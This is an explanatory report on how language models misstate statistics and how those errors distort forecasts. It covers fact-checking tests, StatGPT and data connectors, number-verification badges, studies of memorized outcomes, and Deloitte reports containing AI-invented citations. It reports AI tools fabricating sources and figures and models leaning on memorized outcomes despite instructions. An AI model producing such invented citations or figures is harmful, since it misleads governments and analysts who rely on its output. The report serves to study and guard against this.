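| Rounded figure, well off the true one | 94% | 95% |
| Range that excludes the true figure | 92% | 93% |
| Random number with as many digits | 89% | 97% |
| Raised by 10% and written in words | 86% | 84% |
| Minus sign added to a percentage | 33% | 55% |
| Digits hidden behind # signs | 20% | 26% |
| No change (the claim is true) | 24% | 17% |

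The models detected most ordinary alterations, even a 10% increase. They often treated a minus sign as a typing error, which matters for growth rates and budget balances. The hidden digits are less worrying because a claim without a number is incomplete rather than false.

The last row shows the false alarms that come with this vigilance. Suppose 20 of 100 figures are wrong, and a checker rejects 90% of wrong figures and 24% of right ones. It flags 18 wrong figures and about 19 right ones. Of the 63 or so that pass, two are wrong, so the error rate falls from 20% to about 3%. Some of GPT-5's false alarms may have been reasonable, because Aarnes and Setty had removed the fact-checkers' summaries, and what remained may not always have been enough to settle the claim.

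Showing the models examples of altered claims made them reject more claims, both false and true. With its reasoning mode on, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 88% of the false minus signs, up from 59%, but accepted 63% of the true claims, down from 72%.

These results apply to wrong values. Yadav and colleagues found that AI judges are less reliable on mismatched figures, so it helps to also paste in the table's notes and the full specification. If the model quotes the row, column heading and date that support the number, the analyst can find them in a few seconds.

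### Which check to do first

No study has timed these checks against one another, so the order below is a judgement based on the results above, and the times are rough.

| Rank | Check | Time | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare rate, count and exposure, or parts and whole | Under a minute if the figures are at hand | A mismatch proves an error and often reveals its cause |
| 2 | Ask whether a pasted page supports the figure | 1–2 minutes with the page open | Catches most wrong values, with many false alarms |
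| 3 | Ask a second, accurate model | 1–2 minutes | Can expose errors that the first model repeats every time |
| 4 | Ask the same model again in new conversations | 1–2 minutes | Exposes guesses but not well-learned errors |
| 5 | Ask for a range | Seconds | Shows which of several figures to check first |

Pasting a page into the prompt would rank first if the analyst always had the right page. The range ranks last because its stated confidence is so unreliable without a correction, though requesting one along with the figure takes almost no extra effort. Running all five checks takes five to ten minutes, and an analyst can often find the official table in that time.

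## Fetching figures from official databases instead of recalling them

Some tools get figures from a statistical agency's database instead of relying on the model's memory. The model turns the analyst's question into a query, and a program runs it on the database. The model still has to work out which figure the analyst wants.

### One request through StatGPT

StatGPT, which the IMF developed with the software company EPAM, works this way. It queries databases that use SDMX, a standard format in which agencies exchange statistics. In one example from the Global Trusted Data Commons' *GTDC Portal User Guide*, which covers a website that runs StatGPT, a user types "Show the unemployment rate in the US over the last 5 years." StatGPT's *CLAUDE.md*, a guide to its code, lists six steps for such a request:

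1. Put the question into a standard form.
2. Pick out the country and the dates. The user guide's example filters run from January 2020 to December 2025, which is six calendar years, not five.
3. Find the indicator, using keywords, similarity of meaning and a language model's judgement. Here it is "Unemployment rate".
4. Choose a dataset that has this indicator, such as the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*.
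5. Check that the dataset has values for that country and period.
6. Run the query and show the values, with a link to the source.

The user can open a list of the processing steps and change the filters, so a wrong country or period is easy to spot and correct. The choice of dataset needs more thought. For example, the *World Economic Outlook* contains projections as well as past values, so its figure for a recent year may be an IMF estimate rather than the rate the US government published.

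If several datasets fit, StatGPT prompts the user to choose one. In another of the guide's examples, a user wants Japan's government debt for 2023, and StatGPT offers two datasets. It recommends the first, which gives the debt in yen and as a share of GDP, for a general overview. The second covers "portfolio investment in government debt securities". The user picks the second, and StatGPT prompts them to specify the countries in which Japan holds these investments. That dataset therefore seems to cover other governments' debt held by Japanese investors, not debt owed by Japan's government, so the user would get an exact official figure for something other than the debt they wanted.

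People often ask for statistics without specifying a source or an exact measure. For example, Tebrake took a request for "some economic growth and inflation indicators" for the G7 and listed 20 places to look and 11 measures that might fit.

### What the IMF claims for it

Tebrake and colleagues write that StatGPT gives users the exact published figures "every time". In a slide presentation, Tebrake also promises "no hallucinations", saying that the user controls the query and the answer comes from a database. The reasoning is sound for copying, because a table that software fills directly from a database can't contain an invented number. But the query may still retrieve the wrong number. The code guide also lists tools that search publications and the web, and figures from these tools carry the same risks as figures from any chatbot that searches.

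There seems to be no published test of StatGPT's accuracy. EPAM says more than 100 people from statistical organisations evaluated version 2.0 on eight public datasets, but their feedback doesn't provide an error rate. The IMF's summary of its paper gives no StatGPT score to compare with the 17% that ChatGPT scored in separate conversations. Asking StatGPT the same G7 question 25 times would be an easy way to get one.

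### Connectors for ordinary chatbots

Analysts can also query some official databases from the chatbot they already use. Several agencies publish *connectors*, small programs that pass a model's request to a database and return the result. Most of these connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside data and software.

- The Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia's *MCP Servers* offer more than 1,000 tables, with data back to 1920, to Claude, ChatGPT and other assistants.
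- India's statistics ministry launched a trial version with seven statistical products in February 2026, as described in Business Today's *National Statistics Office unveils MCP to plug official data directly into AI* (2026). It later extended this to 21, according to Construction World's *Government Launches Model Context Protocol Server*.
- The US Census Bureau has a public connector that does not yet cover all its data, as FedScoop reported.
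- Google has offered one for Data Commons, its large collection of public datasets, since September 2025. Shah (2025), in *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, presents it as a way to reduce invented figures.

Anyone can write a connector, so users have reason to check who made it and what it leaves out. The cyanheads *imf-mcp-server* page, for instance, describes an independent developer's connector to IMF data. Its default list of datasets omits older releases, such as the October 2025 *World Economic Outlook*. A forecaster who wants to know what the IMF expected at that time has to change a setting; otherwise, the model may use the current release.

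### How much a database helps

*FinRetrieval* (2026) tested how well AI agents find financial data with a database connector and with only web search. Claude answered 90.8% of the questions correctly with the connector and 19.8% with web search alone. The gap would probably be smaller for well-known statistics, which are easier to find on the web.

Across eight set-ups with the connector, agents gave 524 wrong answers. Of these, 22 came from data the database had mislabelled, one from a technical failure, and 501 from the agent's own wrong decisions. Some agents confused periods, because a company's first financial quarter may not start in January, and "2025" can mean the financial year that began or ended in 2025. The study attributes Claude's lower accuracy outside the US (87.8%, against 93.4% inside) to these differences in how financial periods are defined.

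Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *FinVeriQA*, asked Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, for the current share prices of ten large companies. Without data, its answers were off by 210% on average, and none was within 5% of the real price. When it was given a live quote, all ten were exact. Most of the 210% came from Amazon, which the model put at $3,400 when the price was $254, and Alphabet, which it put at $1,630 when the price was $323. Both answers match prices from before the companies split their shares. Without those two, the average error would be about 57%, still too large for the answers to be useful.

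Mistral-7B is much weaker than the models most analysts use, but today's share price isn't in a stronger model's training data either. The researchers also tested newer models, but on financial arithmetic, not prices. GPT-5 got 49 of 50 calculations right. On the full set of 100, Ministral 3 8B got 72% right and Mistral-7B got 29%.

The closest evidence for official-style data is the earlier check of 50 figures in *DataSTORM*'s reports on armed conflict. In that check, 94% of the figures came from a suitable query, but only 86% matched the query's result.

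Access to a database doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. The researchers gave OpenAI's deep research agent the same conflict data as a file, but only 23% of the claims in its reports came from that data, and the rest came from the web. DataSTORM drew 66% of its claims from the data. An analyst who has turned on a connector should still check the source of each figure.

### Checking the number before the reader sees it

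In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, Solatorio (2025) of the World Bank presents a method for catching copying errors like DataSTORM's. A small program checks the model's figures before they appear on screen.

First the system fetches data records. Each record has an identifier, an indicator, a country or other entity, a date, a value and a unit, plus details such as the dataset's version. When the model writes a number, it attaches the identifier of the record that the number came from. The program looks up the record, compares the two values under rules set in advance, and labels the number:

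- *Verified*: the number passes, and the reader sees a badge with details of the source.
- *Flagged*: the number fails, and the reader sees a warning.
- *Bare*: the model attached no record, so the number appears without any mark.

There are four kinds of rule. The number may have to match exactly, or match after rounding. It may use another scale, such as 16.75 thousand for 16,750. Or it may fall within a tolerance, provided the text includes a word such as "about". The tolerance rule is

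|number shown − value in record| ≤ max(*δ*, *ρ* × |value in record|)

where *δ* is a fixed margin and *ρ* a proportional one.

Solatorio uses the example of economic growth in the Philippines in 2024, which the World Bank puts at 5.7%. If the tolerance rule uses *δ* = 0.1 points and *ρ* = 5%, the larger margin is 0.05 × 5.7 = 0.285 points, so any number from 5.415% to 5.985% is close enough.

| What the model writes | Record attached? | Rule | Label |
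|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Yes | Exact | Verified |
| 6% | Yes | Exact | Flagged |
| 6% | Yes | Rounded to a whole number | Verified |
| About 5.5% | Yes | Tolerance | Verified |
| 5.5% | Yes | Tolerance | Flagged, because "about" is missing |
| 5.7% | No | Any | Bare |

The rounding rule can let sizeable errors through because it rounds both numbers before comparing them. With rounding to whole numbers, 6.4% would also pass, since 6.4 and 5.7 both round to 6. Rounding to one decimal place is much safer for growth rates, and Solatorio suggests it as a rule agencies could set.

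Only the checking program decides which numbers get a badge, so the model can't create one by writing "verified". Solatorio proves this and several similar properties, but they follow from how the program works and don't show how many errors it would prevent in practice. If the model often fails to attach records, most numbers will have no badge. A growth rate that the model calculates from two records matches neither, so it can't get a badge unless the system also stores the result as a record.

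More seriously, the program checks the number against the record but doesn't check the sentence around it. If the model attaches the record for 2023 to a sentence about 2024, the number still passes, and the reader has to open the badge and read the date to catch the error.

Rajpurohit and colleagues saw a similar failure in their own system, which also uses a program to check numbers. When they asked how NVIDIA's revenue and margins had changed in the last quarter, the system answered that revenue was $7.10 billion, up 7.6%, and left out the margins. The figures came from a file of sample data about AMD, a rival chip maker, but they passed the check because they matched the system's notes. The prototype used the sample file because its link to company filings wasn't finished, but the checker would also miss any other mix-up between companies.

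### What can still go wrong

The model may choose a related but wrong series, such as GDP not adjusted for inflation, or an index instead of a rate. Even if it chooses the right series, it can read the wrong cell. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) describes how this can happen with Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, whose data service returns a table as one long list of values. A program then has to work out which position in the list corresponds to each cell.

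A table of three countries over four years might be stored as a list, country by country. Counting from zero, the third country is number 2 and the second year is number 1, so the third country's value for the second year is at position 2 × 4 + 1 = 9. A program that assumes the list runs year by year would look at position 1 × 3 + 2 = 5 and return the second country's value for the same year, which is a believable number, without an error message.

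Models can also make arithmetic errors after retrieving figures. In the FinVeriQA tests, Mistral-7B turned a fall of 9.44% into a rise of 6.83%, and Ministral 3 8B often got the size of a change right but dropped the minus sign. Python code got all 100 calculations right, so an analyst should have the model write and run code, or redo the calculation in a spreadsheet.

The data a tool fetches is sometimes wrong. Rajpurohit and colleagues took 60 questions about company filings and changed the key figure in each source passage by 18% or 27%. When Mistral-7B answered from the altered passages, comparing its answers with those passages caught 35% of the errors. Comparing them with the original passages caught 77%, and missed only answers that gave some other figure from the original. For DeepSeek-R1-8B, a model that reasons before it answers, the rates were 68% and 90%. These are best cases,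 because the researchers knew the originals were right. Still, they are a good reason to check a figure against the agency's own table rather than the copy the tool fetched.

Finally, many figures that forecasters need aren't in any official database. For example, a robotaxi company's total mileage is unavailable if the company keeps it private and no agency publishes it. Base rates are often missing too, because nobody has compiled a list of similar cases.

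### Tool, table or search

| What the analyst needs | Where to start |
|---|---|
| One figure that a forecast or decision depends on | The agency's table, with its notes |
| One series for many countries or years | StatGPT or a connector, then a comparison with the agency's table |
| A figure whose official name or source is unclear | A chatbot, to list the possible measures and datasets, then the table |
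| A company's own figure, a recent event or an uncompiled base rate | Ordinary search, then the original document or a count by hand |

Analysts who have only an ordinary chatbot can still narrow the question in stages. Conversable Economist's *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026) describes the IMF team's advice to start with a broad question, choose one dataset, and only then ask for the values.

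When a tool returns a long table, comparing a few values with the official table will usually expose a wrong series, because nearly every value will differ. Scattered copying errors are harder to catch. If one value in ten is wrong, a check of five values will miss the errors 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and a 95% chance of finding at least one requires checking 29 values. Users can avoid these errors more easily by downloading the data file, which StatGPT allows, instead of copying numbers from the model's written answer.

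## How a wrong figure changes a forecast

A wrong figure can ruin a forecast or barely change it, depending on how the forecaster uses it. The examples below use invented figures to keep the arithmetic simple.

### Figures multiplied together

Suppose a robotaxi fleet has 1,000 cars, each car drives 50,000 miles a year, and cars like these have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. The fleet will drive 50 million miles in a year, so the forecast should be 0.5 fatal crashes. Now suppose a language model supplies all three figures, and each is 1.3 times the true value. None of them would look odd on its own, but the forecast would be 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 = 2.2 times what it should be, or 1.1 crashes.

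Errors don't always point the same way. If each figure is equally likely to be 1.3 times too high or 1.3 times too low, and the errors are independent, there are eight equally likely combinations. In six of them, one error cancels another and the result is off by a factor of only 1.3. In the other two, all three errors agree and the result is off by 2.2. For *n* independent figures that are each off by a factor *f*, the typical error in the product is about

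*f* to the power √*n*

which for three figures is 1.3 to the power 1.73, or 1.6.

Errors cancel less when they have a common cause, for example if a model takes both the fleet size and the mileage per car from the same optimistic press release. If the errors have correlation *ρ* (measured on a logarithmic scale, because the figures multiply), the exponent becomes √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρ*). With three figures, a correlation of 0.5 raises the typical error from a factor of 1.6 to 1.9, and a correlation of 1 raises it to the full 2.2.

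When a forecaster divides one supplied figure by another, errors that change both by the same proportion cancel out. If a model gives both the crashes and the miles driven for 16 months instead of 12, each figure is about a third too high, but the crash rate is still right. If only the miles cover 16 months, the rate is a quarter too low. It therefore matters more that the two figures cover the same period and place than that each is exactly right.

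### Rates and exposure

Forecasting questions usually ask whether there will be at least one crash, not how many to expect. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, the answer is

chance of at least one = 1 − exp(−rate × exposure)

The formula comes from dividing the year's driving into *n* short stretches. If the expected number of crashes is *λ*, each stretch has a *λ*/*n* chance of containing one, and the chance of no crash in any stretch is (1 − *λ*/*n*)ⁿ. As the stretches get shorter, this approaches exp(−*λ*). The chance of at least one crash is therefore 39% with 0.5 expected crashes, and 67% with the 1.1 that the model's inflated figures produce. Three modest errors have changed the forecast from probably no crash to probably at least one.

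The table shows what happens when a model gives a rate twice as high as the true one.

| Expected events at the true rate | Chance of at least one | Chance with the doubled rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| 0.1 | 10% | 18% | 9 points |
| 0.7 | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| 1 | 63% | 86% | 23 points |
| 3 | 95% | 99.8% | 5 points |
| 5 | 99.3% | Over 99.9% | Under 1 point |

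Doubling the rate changes the forecast most when about one event is expected. It changes the forecast very little when many are expected, because at least one is nearly certain either way. Doubling the exposure has the same effect, since the formula uses only the product of rate and exposure.

In the first row, the probability doubles, although it rises by only one percentage point. That difference matters little for a forecasting score, but an insurer who expects to pay $1 billion if the event happens would set aside $20 million instead of $10 million.

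The formula also fails if events cluster. If one bad software update can cause several crashes in a week, the chance of at least one crash in the year is lower than the formula gives for the same expected number of crashes.

### A wrong base rate

Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment that new evidence should make to a base rate, and it is simplest in odds:

new odds = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio

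The *likelihood ratio* is how many times as likely the evidence is if the event will happen as if it won't. Suppose a regulator opens an investigation into a fleet, and investigations are ten times as likely when a recall is coming as when one isn't. With a base rate of 2%, the odds of a recall rise from 2:98 to 20:98, a probability of 20/118, or 17%. If a model supplies a base rate of 10% instead, a forecaster who interprets the evidence just as correctly will raise the odds from 10:90 to 100:90, a probability of 53%.

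| Likelihood ratio | Result from a 2% base rate | Result from a 10% base rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 2% | 10% | 8 points |
| 10 | 17% | 53% | 36 points |
| 100 | 67% | 92% | 25 points |
| 1,000 | 95% | 99% | 4 points |

Very strong evidence makes the base rate almost irrelevant, but forecasters rarely have such evidence. With evidence of ordinary strength, the gap between the two forecasts is much wider than the gap between the two base rates. A wrong likelihood ratio distorts the forecast in the same way, because Bayes' rule multiplies it by the base rate, expressed as odds.

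Telling a model to start from a base rate or use Bayesian reasoning doesn't reliably improve its forecasts. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 37 prompts on four models from 2024. Asking for the base rate first improved the Brier score by 0.011, too little to distinguish from chance. Asking for Bayesian reasoning worsened it by 0.03 and pushed the forecasts further from 50%. The study didn't investigate why. The models may have made up the numbers they put into Bayes' rule, which would then have turned poor guesses into confident forecasts.

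### What the error costs

If an event has a true probability *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term is the unavoidable uncertainty. The second is the penalty for error, the square of the gap between the forecast and the true probability. In the recall example, the gap between 17% and 53% adds about 0.13, raising the expected score from 0.14 to 0.27. That is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question, so the forecaster would have done better without the base rate.

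A forecast that is 5 percentage points off has a squared error of 0.0025, while one that is 30 points off has an error of 0.09, which is 36 times as large. An analyst with limited time should therefore look for the one figure that could move the forecast by 30 points before correcting several that could each move it by 5.

A single outcome can't show whether the figure was wrong. If the recall happens, the forecaster who said 53% scores 0.22 and the one who said 17% scores 0.69, so the wrong base rate appears to have helped. The harm to accuracy is visible only in the average score over many questions.

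### Models that misremember similar events

Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, looked for this harm in real forecasts. They used questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events and the price of a "yes" bet serves as the crowd's probability. They asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 what they remembered about 1,300 markets that had closed in 2023 and 2024. They also asked for forecasts on 1,350 markets that were still open. The models had no web search.

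The researchers sorted a model's recall of each event into one of four groups: the right outcome with accurate details, the right outcome with some wrong details, the wrong outcome, or no memory of the event. In an example of the second group, one model knew that Anna Sawai had won an Emmy but put the ceremony on 22 September instead of 15 September. For each question, the researchers found the ten past markets with the most similar wording and calculated the share in each group.

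The coefficient for wrong memories was 0.20, which means that if a model misremembered the outcomes of all ten similar markets, its squared error would be 0.20 higher than if it had recalled all ten outcomes correctly but got some details wrong. The coefficient for missing memories, measured against the same baseline, was 0.07. Each wrong memory among the ten therefore adds about 0.02 to the squared error, and each missing one adds about 0.007.

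An increase of 0.20 is very large on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, but it is an extreme case. When the models claimed to remember an event, they usually had the outcome right, so two models will more often differ by one or two memories out of ten, which is a score difference of 0.02 to 0.04.

The order of the two coefficients makes sense because a model that recalls no similar cases can still give a cautious forecast, while one that recalls them incorrectly starts from a wrong base rate. The link also disappeared when random or unrelated markets replaced the ten similar ones, so it isn't just a result of some models being worse at everything.

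The study can't show that recall errors caused the bad forecasts. It compares different models on the same question, so the question's difficulty can't explain the result. But a model trained on little text about central banks, for example, may both recall past rate decisions incorrectly and forecast new ones badly. Bhaskara and colleagues acknowledge this and present recall errors only as a warning sign.

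It is also unclear which questions the 0.20 and 0.07 coefficients come from. The paper describes them as results for forecasts, but it describes its main regression the same way, and the appendix lists that regression under markets that had already closed. The models may have learned the outcomes of those markets in training. If the two coefficients also come from closed markets, they partly show that models that recall similar events poorly also recall the event itself poorly. For markets that were still open, the link between good recall and good forecasts was less than half as strong, and it was no longer distinguishable from zero under a score that penalizes confident errors more heavily.

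The outcomes of the open markets weren't known yet, so the researchers measured each forecast's distance from the market price. Prices are good forecasts, but a model's forecast can differ from the price and still turn out to be right.

Finally, models that remembered both the outcome and the details did not do detectably better than models that remembered only the outcome (a coefficient of 0.015, with a margin of error of about 0.06 either way). This doesn't show that wrong statistics are harmless, because the questions were about whether something happened, not how much of it there was, and the AI fact-checker had instructions to overlook errors of up to about 10%.

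### Inflation forecasts, remembered and real

A model without search has no recent figures to start from. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *ChatMacro*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, show how this affected forecasts of US inflation. Every hour from 13 May 2024 to 30 June 2025, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo for the inflation rate in the current month and each of the next twelve, before any of those rates were known. In October 2025 they repeated the exercise for dates back to January 2019, and told the model to use only what was known on each date.

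The researchers compared the model's estimates for the current month with those of the Cleveland Fed, which publishes a daily estimate before the official figure comes out. OpenAI's documents give different dates for the end of the model's training data, and the researchers used the earlier one, April 2023.

| Period | ChatGPT's squared error as a multiple of the Cleveland Fed's | ChatGPT wrong on direction | Cleveland Fed wrong on direction |
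|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 to April 2023, covered by training | 2.2 | 24% | 18% |
| May 2023 to April 2024, past but probably not covered | 12.8 | 67% | 8% |
| May 2024 to June 2025, real time | 7.3 | 54% | 15% |

ChatGPT's inflation forecasts looked respectable for the years in its training data and poor for the period afterwards. In real time, it was wrong more often than not about whether inflation would rise or fall. Its forecasts for the year ahead barely changed during the 13 months, regardless of how inflation moved.

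The real-time errors were still small in absolute terms, typically about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for the Cleveland Fed. Inflation was calm in that period, so even a stale forecast was close to the actual rate. An analyst who only needed to know whether inflation was nearer 3% or 6% could have used either source.

The model also listed sensible-looking sources, such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the IMF, but the researchers found no significant correlation between the sources it cited and the numbers it gave. When they added the top ten Bing results to the prompt, the forecasts varied more but did not necessarily become more accurate. The researchers don't publish figures for that test. GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, so its error rates are weak evidence about current models, though any model without search will eventually start from outdated figures.

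One forecast suggests why the earlier years looked so good. When the researchers had the model forecast US inflation a year ahead as if it were May 2021, it answered 8.6% in 17.5% of its attempts, close to the actual May 2022 rate of 8.5%. Inflation hadn't been above 5% in the ten years before May 2021.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) argue in *The Memorization Problem* that no instruction can stop a language model from using outcomes it memorized in training. They asked GPT-4o whether US economic growth would exceed 2.5% in a given quarter and told it to ignore everything after 2010. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of the time for later quarters covered by its training data. For quarters after its training data ended, it was right 40% of the time. That last figure is imprecise because there were only a handful of such quarters, but it is far below 98%.

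Some researchers argue that testing a language model on past events can't separate forecasting skill from memory. A right answer could come from either, and a model that knows the outcome may give a wrong answer to comply with an instruction to forget it. Removing names and dates from the question often doesn't solve the problem. GPT-4o identified the furniture company Ethan Allen, the quarter and the year from the transcript of an investor call in which researchers had replaced every name, number, place and date.

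Newer models have the same problem. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, reports that removing questions whose answers DeepSeek V4 could have learned in training lowered accuracy by 7 to 11 percentage points. An analyst who tests a model by asking it to "forecast" the 2022 inflation rate therefore learns little about how well it will forecast next year's rate. Such a test also hides the damage from wrong figures, because a model that learned the outcome in training can give the right answer even when its inputs are wrong.

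### Forecasts with search

Current forecasting systems look up recent information, which should replace many outdated or misremembered figures. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight recent models on 287 questions as of 1 July 2026, after the models' training had ended, and let them read only material published before that date.

Search improved the Brier scores of all eight models. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 0.21 to 0.17, and the score of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with freely available weights, fell from 0.24 to 0.18. On the 54 questions with a Polymarket price, the best three models did slightly better than the market. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that such comparisons are circular if a model can look up the price and copy it, but Wang and colleagues blocked known prediction-market sites.

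With search, the models' average score went from worse than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, to better than 0.25 on 41 questions, and from better to worse on 11. On another 76 questions, it was worse than 0.25 with or without search. Search therefore left about a quarter of the questions with forecasts that scored worse than always saying 50%.

The researchers then read the models' research logs for some of the failures. In one, several models trusted a specific launch date from social media over a newer official statement. In another, every published box-office forecast for a film was too high, and the models repeated the consensus. In a third, a model applied one coin's production timeline to a different coin, which is a forecasting example of a mismatched figure. Wang and colleagues don't count how many of the failures came from wrong or mismatched figures, and no other study seems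 to have either.

Among the eight models, those that read the most pages gained the most from search, with a correlation of 0.83. This result and the PwC finding that more searching led to worse citations can both be true, because a model that has read fifty pages may attach a fact to the wrong link and still have a better idea of what will happen.

Search also brings in false information. Zhang and Stadie (2026) found in *One Fabrication Is Enough* that a false news report changed a model's forecast about three times as often as a genuine one did.

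Despite these faults, the best systems forecast well on average. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, they are now about as accurate on a standard set of questions as *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from people who worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams. Good Judgment's business depends on those teams, but the objection is fair. Either way, a system that forecasts well on average can still make large errors on the questions where a key figure was wrong.

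### People who forecast with an assistant

The best-known experiment on people seems to contradict much of the arithmetic above. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 people forecast six quantities, such as a share index and the number of migrants arriving in Europe by sea. Some had a GPT-4 Turbo assistant instructed to reason like a superforecaster, and others had one instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. A control group had an older, weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts.

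People with the good assistant had errors 24% smaller than the control group's, and people with the bad assistant had errors 28% smaller, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet the bad assistant's own forecasts were between 13% and 471% too high, while the good assistant's were off by 4% to 55%.

Much of this depends on one question, which asked for the computing power of the Bitcoin network in a unit that makes the number enormous. Many participants gave answers that were far too low, and the researchers suspect that some of them confused it with the price of a bitcoin. The bad assistant's estimate was 57% too high, but it was for the right quantity, which made it much more useful than a sensible estimate of the price. The typical answer from its users was about 100,000 times higher than those in the other groups. Without this question, the good assistant cut errors by 41% and the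 bad one by 29%.

So even a poor assistant can help someone who has no idea of the scale of the answer, though an analyst who already knows it has less to gain. The experiment can't show that either assistant was better than no AI, because the control group also had a chatbot.

The results for groups are less encouraging. The researchers combined the forecasts in each group by taking the median, a common method. Without the Bitcoin question, the medians had an average error score of 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the good assistant and 0.28 with the bad one. The bad assistant therefore nearly doubled the group's error, even though it had helped individuals. A likely explanation is that a median already ignores wild guesses, so the group gained little from having fewer of them, while the assistant pushed everyone's forecasts in the same direction. With the Bitcoin question included,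 the bad assistant's group did best, so six questions are too few to show whether a bad assistant makes group forecasts worse.

Shared errors are a concern even when people use different models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on people. Averaging their forecasts therefore gains little, as with Kohli's nine models, which counted for about two independent votes. If the errors are equally large, averaging the three models would reduce the typical error by only 8%, compared with 32% for three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2.

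The 0.77 probably exaggerates the problem, because Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two forecasters both say 30% and the event happens, both are off by 70 points, even if 30% was the right probability. But all three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average, and averaging their forecasts can't remove a bias they share.

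Spiro found no sign that this bias had spread to Metaculus forecasters after ChatGPT's launch. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are unusually good, so they may be less likely than other people to copy a chatbot.

How people use a model may matter more than which model they use. In the pilot study *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) had small teams forecast Polymarket questions with or without AI, and afterwards sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

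| How people worked | Number of people | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the model to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| Went back and forth with the model, adding their own reasoning | 9 | 0.038 |

The models on their own averaged 0.055. People who used AI to confirm a guess did worse than people without AI, and worse than if they had said 50% every time. Ming's notes suggest they used the model to support their reasoning rather than to challenge it.

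Groups of nine are very small, and members of the same team weren't independent. The people who did best also scored higher on curiosity and intellectual humility, so they might have done well with any method. Ming is planning a larger study that will assign people to a way of working where possible. Until that study has results, it is safer to ask the model what would make a figure wrong than to ask whether it looks right.

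## Wrong figures in policy documents, and why readers miss them

Tests measure how often models make mistakes, but not how many of those mistakes are published. In 2025 and 2026, academics, journalists and lawyers found false references in several government documents, with AI as the admitted or likely cause. Nearly all the errors they found were invented sources. Wrong statistics would do more damage to a forecast, but they hardly appear in these cases, probably because they are harder to notice.

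### Two reports by Deloitte

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system that automates welfare penalties. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. According to *Accounting Times*, Chris Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report attributed invented work to his colleagues, and the *Australian Financial Review* broke the story.

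The newspaper's questions appear in the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* (2025). The questions list two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists. Deloitte cited one of them on five pages. It also cited a real article by Terry Carney under a false title to support a point about software design. In the article, Carney argues against excessive conditions on welfare.

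Deloitte admitted that AI had caused the errors. In a letter included in the Australian Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084* (2025), it said staff had given ChatGPT and an in-house tool their source list and draft citations to complete in the right style. They had also asked for a shorter version of a court case summary. Both look like safe clerical tasks because staff supplied the material. Staff checked the results and corrected some errors but missed others.

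Deloitte fixed the references and the court summary and repaid A$97,587 of the A$440,000 contract, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). Deloitte kept all its findings and recommendations. The corrected report disclosed the use of AI to analyse computer code, which the department had approved, but not the AI use that had caused the errors, according to HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*. The department replaced that version in February 2026 to make further corrections.

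In Canada, Deloitte wrote a ten-year staffing plan for the health service of Newfoundland and Labrador. It ran to 526 pages and cost nearly C$1.6 million. Six months after the plan came out, The Independent (Newfoundland and Labrador) found that it had at least four citations to papers that don't seem to exist (*Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*).

Deloitte cited one of these papers for the claim that incentives for existing staff cost less than recruiting and training new ones, and another for the claim that local recruitment is usually the most cost-effective strategy. Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor named as an author in the first citation, said her team had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis and had never had the financial data for one. Gail Tomblin Murphy, named as an author in the second citation, said that paper did not exist.

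Deloitte Canada told *Fortune* that it had used AI only to support a small number of citations and that it stood by its recommendations (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). The province's health department said that the plan's long-term value lay in its model for forecasting staff numbers, and that the false citations did not affect the model (Brake, 2026, *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*). That may well be true of the model, but it doesn't support the two claims about cost. Anyone who stands by a claim after losing its only source either has other evidence for it or never based it on that source.

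According to Canadian Accountant, the province added terms on the risks of AI to its contract templates ten days after the story appeared.

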